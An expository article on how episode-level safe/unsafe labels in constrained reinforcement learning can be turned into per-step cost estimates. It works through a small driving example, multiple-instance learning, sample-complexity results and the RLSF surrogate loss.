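# Assigning Episode-Level Safety Labels to Individual Timesteps in Reinforcement Learning

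## What it means to trace a safety label to single steps

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, receiving a score and adjusting its behavior. Where safety matters, the score is often a single label for a whole run, safe or unsafe. Assigning safety labels to timesteps means turning that label into a number for each decision in the run, so that training can correct the decisions that made the run unsafe and engineers can find where it went wrong.

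Suppose a simulated car makes 400 steering and braking decisions while crossing a town. A reviewer watches the recording and marks the drive unsafe, without noting when the problem occurred. The cause may have been a lane change at decision 212, the car's speed as it approached the junction ten seconds earlier, or both. Anyone who wants to retrain the car has only that one safe-or-unsafe label to work out which of the 400 decisions were at fault.

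The car's *state* at each moment consists of its speed and position, the vehicles around it, and any other information available to its software. The car takes an *action*, such as braking or changing lane, and a new state follows. A state and the action taken in it make one *step*. The *policy* is the rule that picks actions from states, usually a neural network with some randomness in its choices. Training changes the policy. One complete run is an *episode*, which many papers call a trajectory or rollout. The reviewer's verdict is a *safety label*, and the reviewer is the *labeler*, which may be a person or a program. The *reward* is a number for each step that measures progress on the task. A reward for driving is easy to write down. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, suggest using the time the car takes to reach its destination.

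### Why constrained training needs a cost for every step

A designer could build safety into the reward by subtracting points for dangerous behaviour, but would then have to decide how many seconds of travel time a near miss is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. Each step has a second number, its *cost*, which measures how undesirable the step is for safety, and a *threshold* limits the total. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, state it in essentially this form:

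$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost, *b* is the threshold, and 𝔼 is the average over the episodes the policy produces. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, except at γ = 1, where all steps count equally. In the benchmark tasks of Low and colleagues, the cost of a step is 0 or 1, the threshold is 25, and an episode lasts between 100 and 1,000 steps. A walking robot with a speed limit may therefore break the limit on 25 steps out of 1,000. Because the constraint applies to the average, a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes exceed the threshold.

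The constraint is a sum over steps, and the usual algorithms depend on that. Alongside the policy, they train a second network to predict the remaining cost from a given state, and they use its predictions to judge actions. The episode's label alone could be made to fit the formula by assigning a cost of 1 to the last step of every unsafe drive. This is valid only if the state records earlier events, because a drive with a dangerous lane change may end in exactly the same way as a quiet one. Even then, all 400 decisions lead to the same final cost, so the algorithm needs many drives to identify which decisions mattered. It needs fewer when the cost is assigned to the step where the unsafe action occurred.

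Writing such a cost function by hand is hard. Chirra and colleagues point out that one for driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, account for every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene, and settle questions on which people differ. Computing it in a detailed simulator can also take a lot of computation. Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane, which may be right at low speed to avoid a pothole or an animal, but not at high speed on a clear road. Time spent outside the lane is measurable, but no fixed penalty per second fits both situations, even though a person who watches the two drives can tell them apart.

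Episode labels are fairly easy to obtain, but training needs a cost for each step. A *step credit* is the share of an episode's label that a method attributes to one step. When a policy trains on step credits in place of the unknown true costs, the credits serve as *estimated costs*.

### Three things a step credit may mean

Say a method gives decision 212 a credit of 0.9. One reading is that the violation occurred there: at decision 212 the car did what the safety rule forbids. This is a claim about the rule, and anyone who had the rule could check it by looking at that moment of the drive. (A rule with a budget blurs it somewhat. The 26th speeding step pushes the robot's total over 25, although each of the 25 before it added just as much.)

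The same 0.9 could also mean that a bad outcome became predictable at decision 212. An informed observer would have given the drive a modest chance of ending badly up to that point, and a high chance afterwards. This forecast depends on what usually happens next under the driving policy. It can rise sharply when a patch of ice comes into view, without any decision by the car.

The credit could instead be a causal claim that the drive would have been safe, or more likely to be safe, if the car had done something else at decision 212. This is the hardest of these claims to support because nobody recorded that alternative drive.

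Researchers have not settled on one measure of credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit broadly as the influence of an action on an outcome and collects the many ways researchers have measured it. The survey describes a trade-off between action value and causal influence. The action value, the most common measure, is the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. It is comparatively easy to learn from recorded experience because it captures a statistical association, but it becomes unreliable when the environment changes. Causal influence would hold up better under such changes, but it is notoriously difficult to extract from recordings alone.

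The survey also has a small example that helps show which meaning one needs. An agent moves through a few positions towards a goal, and its first move alone decides whether it gets there. Any policy that makes the right first move is optimal, whatever it does afterwards. Every later move is therefore fine for control, even though none of them contributed to the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that solving the control problem is not enough to solve credit assignment.

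This suggests that training a policy is the least demanding use. The estimated costs must be higher for unsafe behaviour than for safe behaviour, in total and on average, and must appear early enough in the episode to help. Credits for violations do this directly. Credits for changes in risk can do it too, since the changes over an episode add up to the difference between the first forecast and the final verdict. Low and colleagues accordingly present their credits as surrogates useful for control, and do not claim to recover the hidden cost of each step.

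An engineer who has to explain a failure needs more from step labels. Only the location of the violation shows which rule the car broke. The rise in predicted risk is a better guide to when a safety driver or a monitoring program could have stepped in, and it may come well before the violation. Assigning responsibility requires the causal meaning, because blaming a decision, or the software module behind it, requires grounds for thinking that a different decision would have led to a different outcome. A credit that only records how often a step precedes trouble doesn't provide those grounds.

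### One hundred short drives

A data set small enough to work through by hand shows these differences. It has 100 driving episodes of three steps each. In each step, the car either cruises (C), follows the vehicle ahead closely (F), or cuts in front of another vehicle (X).

| Episode | Number | Safety label |
|---|---|---|
| C C C | 50 | safe |
| C F C | 10 | safe |
| C F X | 30 | unsafe |
| C C X | 10 | unsafe |

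The labeler's rule, hidden from the learner, is that an episode is unsafe if and only if it contains X. Following closely is allowed.

The 40 X steps should receive all the credit if credit marks violations, but F could also receive some if credit marks the point where risk became predictable. F gives an observer early warning because it raises the forecast probability of an unsafe ending. Of the 100 drives, 40 end unsafe, so the forecast starts at 0.40. It stays there after the first step, which is C in every drive. After C F, 30 of 40 drives end unsafe, so the forecast rises to 0.75. After C C, 10 of 60 do, so it falls to 0.17.

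We cannot tell from these data whether F *caused* any of the unsafe verdicts. For X we can tell from the rule itself, because replacing the X with a C and changing nothing else makes the drive safe. For F, at least two explanations could produce exactly these 100 drives. Close following may leave the car boxed in, so that it cuts in to get out, in which case keeping its distance would have prevented some of the violations. Or a slow lorry ahead may lead to both the close following and the cutting in, in which case the car would have cut in anyway.

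### Copying the label to every step

The simplest method gives each step its episode's label and then averages the labels over all steps of the same type. The score for C is therefore the share of its occurrences that lie in unsafe drives. This method is a natural baseline because it needs no model of how steps combine to determine the episode's label.

| Step type | Occurrences | In unsafe episodes | Score |
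|---|---|---|---|
| C | 220 | 50 | 0.23 |
| F | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| X | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |

The method finds X. It also makes F look dangerous, although the rule ignores F, and it assigns some danger to cruising. This is because a step's score depends on which other steps occur in the same drives. F tends to occur in the same drives as X, so it gets most of the score that X gets.

Collecting more drives in the same proportions would not help, because F would still score 0.75. Changing the mix would change the score. If we add 80 drives of the form C F C, F occurs 120 times, 30 of them in unsafe drives, and its score falls to 0.25, even though the safety rule is the same. The score therefore depends on the behavior of the policy that produced the drives, and when training changes that behavior, scores computed from earlier drives become out of date.

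The copied labels still have some use as estimated costs. Adding up the scores gives 0.68 for C C C, 1.20 for C F C, 1.45 for C C X and 1.98 for C F X, so both safe kinds of drive have lower totals than both unsafe kinds. But because following closely adds 0.75 and cruising only 0.23, training would favor hanging back wherever possible, which lengthens travel time with no gain in safety. If the same scores applied to longer drives, seven steps of uneventful cruising would total 1.59, more than the short drive C C X with its real violation. Over hundreds of steps, the small costs of ordinary driving would outweigh everything else. One repair is a cut-off that counts a step type as unsafe only when its score exceeds one half. RLSF, the algorithm of Chirra and colleagues, trains a neural network on copied labels and applies such a cut-off. On the 100 drives, it would remove the cost for C but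 still wrongly count F as unsafe.

Yet if a single forbidden step is enough to make a drive unsafe, the ten safe drives C F C prove that F is not forbidden. A safe label means that no step in the drive was forbidden, while an unsafe label means only that at least one was. Averaging loses this distinction because it treats both labels as equally informative about each step.

### How the problem reached safety labels

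The difficulty is older than safe reinforcement learning. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Game-playing programs were the obvious case, since a game of chess or checkers yields one result after dozens of moves. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 could already learn during a game, by comparing its evaluation of the current position with the one it reached by looking several moves ahead, and correcting the first towards the second. Richard Sutton generalized this idea in 1988 as temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction moves towards the one that follows it. Chris Watkins's Q-learning combined it with the mathematics of optimal control in 1989. These methods predict how much reward is still to come, and researchers have since used that prediction as the measure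 of credit for most purposes.

Later work set out to move the reward itself. Potential-based shaping, from 1999, assigns each state a potential and rewards the learner for differences in potential between successive states, which leaves the original objective intact under standard assumptions. RUDDER, from 2019, goes further and is the best-known case of return decomposition, which splits an episode's total reward into amounts for single steps. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on language agents unrelated to *TraCeS*, describes RUDDER as redistributing delayed reward to the decisions that make the final outcome predictable. This is the second of the meanings above, and the description doesn't imply the third. Work on hindsight credit assignment, also from 2019, started with a known outcome and assessed how relevant the earlier decisions had been to it.

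For a long time, safe reinforcement learning did not need to trace safety labels to single steps, because its algorithms assumed that the cost of each step and the threshold were known. Human judgments of whole trajectories were first used to learn rewards, notably in work from 2017 that fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of short clips. In 2024, RLSF applied the idea to costs, using binary judgments instead of comparisons, but it still assumed a known threshold. TraCeS dropped that assumption in 2026.

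Language models have since become the most active area of research. In work from 2022 and 2023, people or programs labeled the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, which avoided credit assignment but required many more labels. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, counts 56 core credit assignment methods for language models and 13 borderline ones. Despite the number of methods, *From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) still treats converting sparse outcomes into reliable credit as a central challenge, especially for decisions far from the end of the episode.

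There are three main ways to trace a safety label to single steps. The first gives each step its own score and fits the scores so that combining them by some rule reproduces the labels. With the right rule, this method can clear F. The second goes through the episode in order and assigns each step the change it makes to either the estimated probability that the episode is still safe or the forecast of how it will end. The third alters a step, runs the episode again and compares the outcomes. Only the third could show which of the two stories about the lorry is right, and it needs a simulator, or some substitute, to run the drive again.

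## Decide what the label says and what it can reveal

Because the labeler's rule makes a drive unsafe if it contains even one forbidden step, the ten safe drives C F C show that close following is not forbidden. Under a different rule, the same ten labels might not have shown that any step was allowed. Whoever collects labels should therefore define "unsafe" first, because the choice of method depends on the definition.

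### What each kind of label rules out

The hundred drives were labeled with the any-unsafe-step rule, which makes an episode unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. A safe label on a drive of 400 decisions therefore labels all 400 as safe. The rule suits outright prohibitions, such as the ban on running red lights, where careful driving elsewhere doesn't offset a single lapse.

Many safety limits are budgets instead. Low and colleagues label episodes of their benchmark tasks with a program that adds up the simulator's hidden costs and marks an episode unsafe if the total exceeds 25. A safe episode may contain up to 25 costly steps, so its label doesn't show that any particular step was safe. An unsafe label means that at least 26 steps were costly. A method built for the any-unsafe-step rule would make serious errors on such data. If safe episodes included a few seconds of speeding, it would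 infer that speeding is allowed and would then have to attribute the unsafe labels to something else.

Some simulators and test tracks end the episode at the first violation. The length of the recording then gives the time of the violation, and under the any-unsafe-step rule, every recorded step is labeled safe except the last. This information is easily lost if the log keeps only a score. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a ten-step example in which each step earns points and the count ends at the first step that earns zero or less. A run that earns 1, 1 and −1 fails at step 3 and scores 1 in total, the same as a run that earns 0.1 ten times and never fails. Early stopping also prevents anyone from seeing what the policy would have done after the violation.

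A labeler can also give checkpoint labels, for instance by judging after every 20 steps whether a violation has occurred so far. These labels depend on a further assumption about time, described in the next subsection.

A person who labels a whole drive after watching it often follows no explicit rule, but one label for the drive is still easier to ask for than a score for every moment. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that folds a pile of clothes. Anyone can check the finished pile, but it is unclear how to score each movement. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) adds that a person asked to score every moment may refuse or take too long. Users who rate an interface may even become more negative about it because of all the questions.

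The drawback is that an overall judgment may not break down into steps. A reviewer may reject a drive because it was jerky throughout, or because its speed was fine for a dry road but not for rain. Any method that turns such judgments into step credits adds a modeling assumption that the reviewer didn't provide, such as that the overall impression is a sum of smaller ones.

### When a violation cannot be undone

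Checkpoint labels are most useful when violations are permanent. Low and colleagues state this property, *monotonicity*, as an assumption about the labeling rule Ψ, which equals 1 if a prefix contains no violation yet and 0 if it does:

$$\Psi(\tau_{0:t}) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Psi(\tau_{0:t'}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } t' \ge t$$

Here τ₀:ₜ is the episode up to step *t*. The any-unsafe-step rule has this property. A budget also has it if no cost is negative, because the running total then cannot fall.

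Suppose the reviewer finds the prefix up to step 20 safe and the prefix up to step 40 unsafe. The first violation must lie in steps 21 to 40, because an earlier one would have made the first prefix unsafe and a later one would have left the second prefix safe. The two labels don't show which of those steps it was or whether more violations followed. Asking about the prefix up to step 30 halves the interval, and five such questions are enough to find one step among 20. Nine are enough for a drive of 400 decisions that the reviewer has already marked unsafe. However, a single mistaken answer sends this search into the wrong half, so label spacing and label noise matter in practice. The section on collecting labels reports experiments on both.

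Monotonicity fails when a label describes the present condition rather than the history. A car may drift out of its lane and return, or a robot may knock over a cup and set it upright. A reviewer asked "is everything all right?" could say yes at step 20, no at step 40 and yes at step 60. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) mentions that a language model can make a mistake in the middle of its reasoning and still reach the correct answer. A final label of "correct" therefore doesn't show that any given step was correct. Budgets also stop being monotonic if careful behavior can restore some of the allowance, or if the limit applies to an average. For example, a driver whose average speed is too high at step 40 can bring it down by step 60.

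Without monotonicity, a safe label at step 20 and an unsafe one at step 40 still show that something got worse in between. But the first error may have occurred before step 20 and been repaired by then, and two safe labels in a row no longer rule out an error between them.

One remedy is to change the question to "has anything unacceptable happened so far?", which makes the labels monotone by definition. But a drift that the car corrects within a second then makes the label unacceptable for the rest of the episode, so the labels don't reward a policy for recovering well. That is fine for collisions but probably not for lane-keeping, where a reviewer could instead reserve "unacceptable" for drifts that last or that endanger someone.

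### When different credits fit the same labels

Even with a clear rule and perfect labels, the step credits may remain undetermined. Take the ten C F C episodes out of the example. That leaves 50 safe drives C C C, 30 unsafe drives C F X and 10 unsafe drives C C X. Now give each step type its own probability of being safe, and let the probability that a drive is safe be the product over its steps:

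$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{C F X}) = p_C \, p_F \, p_X$$

Setting *p*_C to 1 makes every C C C drive certain to be safe, and setting *p*_X to 0 makes both kinds of unsafe drive certain to be unsafe. Because *p*_F appears only multiplied by zero, any value from 0 to 1 reproduces all 90 labels. *p*_F is therefore *non-identifiable*, which means that different values of it predict exactly the same data.

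A neural network trained on these drives would still output a number for F. That number would come from the network's initial weights, or from how closely F resembles C or X in the sensor readings, but it would look as reliable as the number for X. Copying each drive's label to its steps would give F a score of 1.00, the same as X, because all 30 remaining F steps are in unsafe drives, even though the labels leave open whether F is safe. If we also removed the ten C C X drives, F and X would always occur together, and we could not tell from the labels which of them the rule forbids.

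Adding a million drives in the same proportions would not help, but one reliable label on a C F C drive would settle the matter. This favors methods that alternate between training and labeling over those that use a fixed data set. A policy that learns to avoid X but still follows other cars closely will produce C F C drives on its own, and the next round of labels will then show that F was not the cause of the unsafe labels.

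A richer label can also help. Suppose the reviewer counts the forbidden steps in each drive: 0 for C C C, 1 for C C X and 1 for C F X. If the count is a sum of step costs, C must cost 0, so X must cost 1 and F must cost 0. The same 90 drives now determine F's cost, which the binary label left open because it does not distinguish one violation from two.

Under a threshold rule, episode labels also leave the scale of the costs undetermined. A cost of 1 per speeding step with a threshold of 25 gives every episode the same label as a cost of 2 with a threshold of 50. Both pairs allow the same policies, so the scale doesn't matter as long as the learned costs are used with their own threshold. But if the learned cost is 2 and an engineer sets the threshold at 25, the robot may speed for only 12 steps instead of 25. Low and colleagues avoid this problem by constraining the share of episodes that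 count as safe.

Other changes to the costs keep every label the same but alter what the costs mean. If all episodes last 1,000 steps, adding 0.1 to the cost of every step and 100 to the threshold changes no labels, but uneventful steps then carry a cost. Suppose instead that each speeding step comes right after a hard acceleration, and that hard accelerations happen at no other time. Moving half the cost of speeding to the acceleration would then leave every completed episode with the same total and label. An engineer who used the costs to find the fault would get a different answer in each case.

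### Bags and their members

The any-unsafe-step problem has long been studied outside reinforcement learning as *multiple-instance learning*. The learner receives *bags* of instances, with a label for each bag but none for the individual instances. *Not-so-supervised* (2018), a survey of medical image analysis, describes the typical case. A hospital has a diagnosis for a whole scan, but marking the diseased patches within it would take too much time and money. The standard assumption is that a single positive instance makes the whole bag positive, and that a bag with none is negative. If bags are episodes, instances are steps and positive means unsafe, this is the any-unsafe-step rule, except that it ignores the order of the steps.

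*Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* (2008) describes a generalized version of multi-instance learning in which a bag is positive only if it satisfies several concepts at once. For example, a driving rule might forbid carrying a loose load at high speed. Any drive in which the car takes on such a load and later accelerates would break the rule. Neither step is a violation alone, so a method that looks for one key step in each unsafe episode would be looking for something that doesn't exist.

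An early result by Blum and Kalai shows that bag labels can be used to learn about individual members when the instances in each bag are independent draws from one distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017) summarizes it as a reduction to learning with one-sided noise. Suppose each instance is given a copy of its bag's label. Positive instances are always labeled correctly, because any bag that contains one is positive. A negative instance is mislabeled whenever another member of its bag is positive, and independence makes the chance of this the same for every negative instance. All negative instances therefore have the same average score, which is below 1, and enough data will separate them from the positive ones.

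So label copying, which failed on F, is sound for independent draws, although it may need a lot of data. If one step in 1,000 is forbidden and episodes last 400 steps, an allowed step is labeled "unsafe" about 33% of the time. If one step in 100 is forbidden, that rises to 98%, and the learner has to distinguish it from the 100% rate for forbidden steps. But the steps of an episode are not independent, since each state depends on the one before. In the full set of hundred drives, F scored far higher than C although the rule allows both, which would happen only by chance if steps were independent.

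*Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) gives bounds that hold even when the members of a bag are not independent. It shows that the number of labeled bags required grows only with a power of the logarithm of the bag size, whatever class of rules the learner uses. It also shows how to turn any efficient learner that copes with one-sided error into an efficient learner for bags. These results concern labeling new bags, however, and on the 90 drives above, a model could label every new bag of the same kinds correctly with any value of *p*_F. High accuracy on episodes is therefore weak evidence that the step scores are right. *Not-so-supervised* notes that multiple-instance classifiers that summarize each bag as one item are often robust but usually cannot label its members.

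### How many labeled episodes a good policy takes

Reinforcement learning theorists have mostly studied how many episode labels a learner needs to find a good policy. They state their results in terms of reward, but the same mathematics applies to cost, which is negative reward. The horizon, *H*, is the number of steps in an episode.

Efroni and colleagues assume that the learner sees the sum of the step rewards at the end of each episode. Each step reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many states (*S*) and actions (*A*). The learner estimates the average reward of each state and action by least squares, choosing the values whose sums come closest to the observed totals. The measure of success is *regret*, the total shortfall over *K* episodes compared with the best policy. If the learner has to discover how actions lead to new states (the dynamics), then up to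 logarithmic factors, and provided that *SA* is at least *H*,

$$\text{regret} \lesssim S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K}$$

The average shortfall per episode falls as 1/√*K*, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. With known dynamics the bound improves to *SAH*√*K*, but the algorithm that achieves this must solve a computationally hard problem before each episode. These guarantees apply to the policy, but Efroni and colleagues point out that one generally cannot reconstruct an episode's step rewards from their sum. Their least-squares estimate is precise only for combinations of steps that can be distinguished using the recorded episodes.

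A count or a sum is more than most safety reviewers provide. Chatterji and colleagues study a single yes-or-no label per episode, which makes theirs the closest of these settings to a safety label. They assume that the label is random and follows a logistic model:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

The learner knows the function φ, which maps an episode τ to *d* bounded numbers, and has to learn the weights *w*. Regret over *N* episodes again grows as √*N*. A computationally efficient version has regret of order *N*^(2/3). It also assumes that φ(τ) is a sum over the episode's steps and that the learner can explore every direction of the feature space.

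The bound also contains a factor that grows roughly as *e*^(B/2), where *B* limits the size of the weights. At *B* = 5, labels can be at most 99.3% predictable and the factor is about 12. At *B* = 10, these figures rise to 99.995% and about 148. A strict rule such as "any X is unsafe" corresponds to very large weights, so the bound is weakest for the cleanest labels. This doesn't prove that clean labels are harder to learn from. The guarantee covers the policy and the estimated probability that a whole episode is good, but not individual steps. Chatterji and colleagues do not assume that each step has a reward, and the best policy may have to remember everything that has happened in the episode.

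Both of these learners choose their own actions. An *offline* learner has only a fixed set of recordings, which is safer for cars, but its success depends on whether the recordings cover what the new policy will do. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by a number *C*, the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of taking some action in some state at a given step and that of the policy that made the recordings. Suppose the recorded policy chose left or right with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always goes left. The new policy is twice as likely to go left at each step, so *C* is 2. But it is about a million times as likely to produce the all-left episode, and a naive analysis of episode labels would depend on that much larger ratio.

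Jia and colleagues prove that *C* is enough. They assume that the label is the exact sum of the step rewards, that this sum lies between 0 and 1, and that the learner searches a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions which contains the true one. With *n* episodes, the error in the estimated value of any policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

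The proof uses the fact that what follows a state depends only on that state and the actions taken from it. If the estimation errors before a frequently visited state varied widely, they would combine with the various continuations to produce wrong totals, and the estimates would fit the labels poorly. But errors that cancel within an episode can go undetected. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that two steps may have large errors of equal size and opposite sign. The estimated value of a policy is then correct, even though both step credits are wrong.

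Ren and Xie give more precise bounds for step rewards between 0 and 1 and a label that equals their sum on average. Their algorithm fits step rewards to the labels and evaluates policies pessimistically, so that it doesn't rely on behavior the recordings barely cover. It comes within about *H*²√(*C*/*n*) of the best policy, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on the *H*² in general. For episodes of *H* = 100 steps, a shortfall of at most 10% of the maximum total requires around a million episodes, ignoring constants and coverage. With a reward label on every step, the corresponding lower bound is around 10,000 episodes, which is smaller by a factor of *H*. The hard case behind the result has a single state at each step and no randomness in the transitions, so the whole factor comes from combining 100 rewards into one label.

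The bounds use different scales, so their exponents are hard to compare directly. For each bound, the table therefore shows how many times as many episodes the learner needs if episodes become ten times as long and the shortfall stays the same share of the largest possible total.

| Work | Label | Learner | Growth in episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, known dynamics | noisy total | acts | none |
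| Efroni and colleagues, unknown dynamics | noisy total | acts | 10 times |
| Chatterji and colleagues, fixed *d* and *B* | yes or no | acts | up to 10,000 times |
| Jia and colleagues | exact total | offline | 1,000 times |
| Ren and Xie | noisy total | offline | 100 times |

Only the last row has a matching lower bound, so the other rows may overstate what is needed. The figure for Jia and colleagues also covers only the error from estimating rewards, and a policy-learning algorithm adds its own error.

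The label column matters more for safety. The reassuring offline results require a label whose expected value is the episode's total cost. A safe-or-unsafe label meets that condition only if the probability of "unsafe" rises in proportion to the total cost. If the label is set by a threshold, that probability jumps from 0 to 1 when the total cost crosses it.

Ren and Xie also say when episode labels recover the step rewards themselves. Their measure compares two candidate reward functions *r* and *r′*, which give an episode the outcomes *R* and *R′*, and looks for the worst pair:

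$$\kappa = \sup_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R')^2\big]}$$

When κ is large, candidates can differ greatly in their step rewards but only slightly in their outcomes. The squared error of the step rewards is at most proportional to κ/*n*, and the number of episodes needed to tell a given pair of candidates apart rises in proportion to that pair's ratio. For sums, κ can be infinite. If two candidates differ only by moving an amount from step 1 to step 2, they give every episode the same total, so the denominator is zero. The bounds on policies still hold. The denominator is also zero for *p*_F in the 90 drives, where changing F changes no outcome.

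### When one mistake decides the label

Learning is much more difficult under the hardest form of the any-unsafe-step rule, which Ren and Xie call the all-success objective. An episode is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Their example works like a combination lock. Each step has two actions, only one of them correct, and the recorded policy chose at random. Each correct action appears in half the recordings, so coverage is very good (*C* is at most 2). But only one episode in 2^H earns a success label, and all the others get the same failure label. To get the expected shortfall below one eighth, any offline learner needs more than 2^(H−2) episodes, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30.

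This is consistent with Sabato and Tishby, whose learner handles large bags easily under the same rule, because the two results concern different tasks. On recordings from a 20-step lock, a model that always predicts "unsafe" is wrong about once in a million episodes, so it classifies bags very well but is no use for finding the one safe path. For the step credits, κ is at least *H*·2^(H−1) in this example, or about 10 million for 20 steps.

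Few real tasks are this severe. In the hundred drives, 60 labels were safe, and each showed that three steps were safe. Ren and Xie show that their method remains efficient when κ and a second coefficient stay small. The second measures how much a difference at one step fades as the algorithm passes values back through the episode, and it is at most 4 if the chance of completing the rest of the episode safely never falls below one half. The practical danger is at the start of training, when a poor policy breaks some rule in almost every long episode and the reviewer marks nearly everything unsafe.

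Checkpoint labels help most when a learner can choose its own actions and the labels contain no errors. On the 20-step lock, such a learner may need 2^20 attempts, about a million, if it gets only one label at the end. With a label after every five steps, it can solve the lock in four parts, each with 32 combinations, and needs at most 128 attempts. If the episode stops at the first wrong action, each failure reveals the correct action at that step, so the learner succeeds after at most 20 failures. An offline learner gains far less from such stops because only about one random recording in 524,000 reaches the last step.

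## Score each step as safe or unsafe on its own

A learner can score each step separately and combine the scores to reproduce the episode labels. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a 2024 algorithm by Chirra and colleagues, uses a neural network to score one state-action pair at a time and combines the scores with the any-unsafe-step rule.

RLSF cuts each episode into segments of equal length, and a labeler who has watched the whole episode applies that rule to each segment. Chirra and colleagues expected people to apply the rule more consistently than they would count violations or give an overall impression. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as the episode. Shorter segments leave fewer steps that could explain an unsafe label, but they require more labels. After each round of labeling, RLSF updates the network, improves the policy using the network's output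 as the estimated cost, and collects new episodes. RLSF assumes that the threshold is known and that the true cost of each step is either 0 or 1.

### Multiplying the step probabilities

The network gives each step a probability *p* of being safe. As in the earlier example, the predicted probability that a segment from step *i* to step *j* is safe is the product

$$P = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t, a_t)$$

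The standard way to fit such a model is to minimize the likelihood loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the label that the segment received. With *y* = 1 for a safe segment and *y* = 0 for an unsafe one, the loss for one segment is

$$L = -\Big[\,y \sum_t \log p_t + (1-y)\log\Big(1 - \prod_t p_t\Big)\Big]$$

On the hundred short drives, this loss is zero only at *p*_C = 1, *p*_F = 1 and *p*_X = 0, because the safe C F C drives rule out any lower value of *p*_F.

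Long segments make this loss hard to minimize. Suppose every step of an unsafe 1,000-step episode has the same probability *p* of being safe. At *p* = 0.5, a typical value for an untrained network, the product *P* is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the loss is practically zero and the episode has almost no effect on training. Safe episodes push the probabilities towards 1, where the loss on an unsafe episode becomes very steep. Its slope with respect to each log *p*_t is *P*/(1 − *P*), which is about 0.6 at *p* = 0.999, 9.5 at 0.9999 and 99.5 at 0.99999. Chirra and colleagues took a few training steps with this loss on whole-episode labels and found that the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

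### Replacing the product

RLSF avoids the product by changing the term for unsafe segments. It replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe with the probability that all of them are:

$$L_{\text{sur}} = -\Big[\,y \sum_t \log p_t + (1-y)\sum_t \log(1 - p_t)\Big]$$

This loss is a sum over single steps, so training amounts to copying each segment's label to its steps and fitting an ordinary classifier. The loss's gradients stayed stable in the same test. In their slides, Chirra and colleagues justify the copying by arguing that the label noise is one-sided, since only safe steps can be mislabeled.

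The best score for each kind of step follows from two counts. Let *d*_g be the number of times the step occurs in safe segments and *d*_b the number of times it occurs in unsafe ones. The step contributes −(*d*_g log *p* + *d*_b log(1 − *p*)) to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{d_g}{p} = \frac{d_b}{1-p} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

RLSF then sets the estimated cost to 1 if *p* is below one half and to 0 otherwise, so a step counts as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

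| Step type | *d*_g | *d*_b | *p* under the replacement loss | Estimated cost | *p* under the exact product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 170 | 50 | 0.77 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cut-off therefore flags F along with X. Clearing F would take 20 more safe drives of the form C F C, which would make *d*_g equal to *d*_b.

Chirra and colleagues prove that the replacement loss is never lower than the exact loss, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the exact loss. But that bound can be very high. At the correct scores, where C and F are certainly safe and X is certainly unsafe, the exact loss is zero but the replacement loss is infinite, because it penalizes scoring C as safe in any unsafe drive. The scores that minimize the replacement loss give the ten safe C F C drives only a 15% chance of being safe.

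The replacement is therefore more stable, but it loses the reasoning that cleared F. Low and colleagues later managed to fit the product directly by summing logarithms and setting a lower limit on each one.

### Why the estimated cost errs on the side of caution

If the labels are correct, a forbidden step never occurs in a safe segment. Its *d*_g is then zero and its estimated cost is always 1. An allowed step should cost 0 but may cost 1, as F does. All the errors therefore go in one direction. For a policy π, Chirra and colleagues show that the difference between the estimated total cost and the true one is

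$$J_{\hat c}(\pi) - J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{c(s_t,a_t)=0 \text{ and } d_b(s_t,a_t) > d_g(s_t,a_t)\}\Big]$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost, *c* is the true cost and *ĉ* is the estimated cost. The right-hand side is the expected discounted number of allowed steps that the cut-off flags. Without discounting, the policy that produced the hundred drives has a true cost of 0.40 per drive, from the 40 X steps, and an estimated cost of 0.80, because the estimate also counts the 40 F steps.

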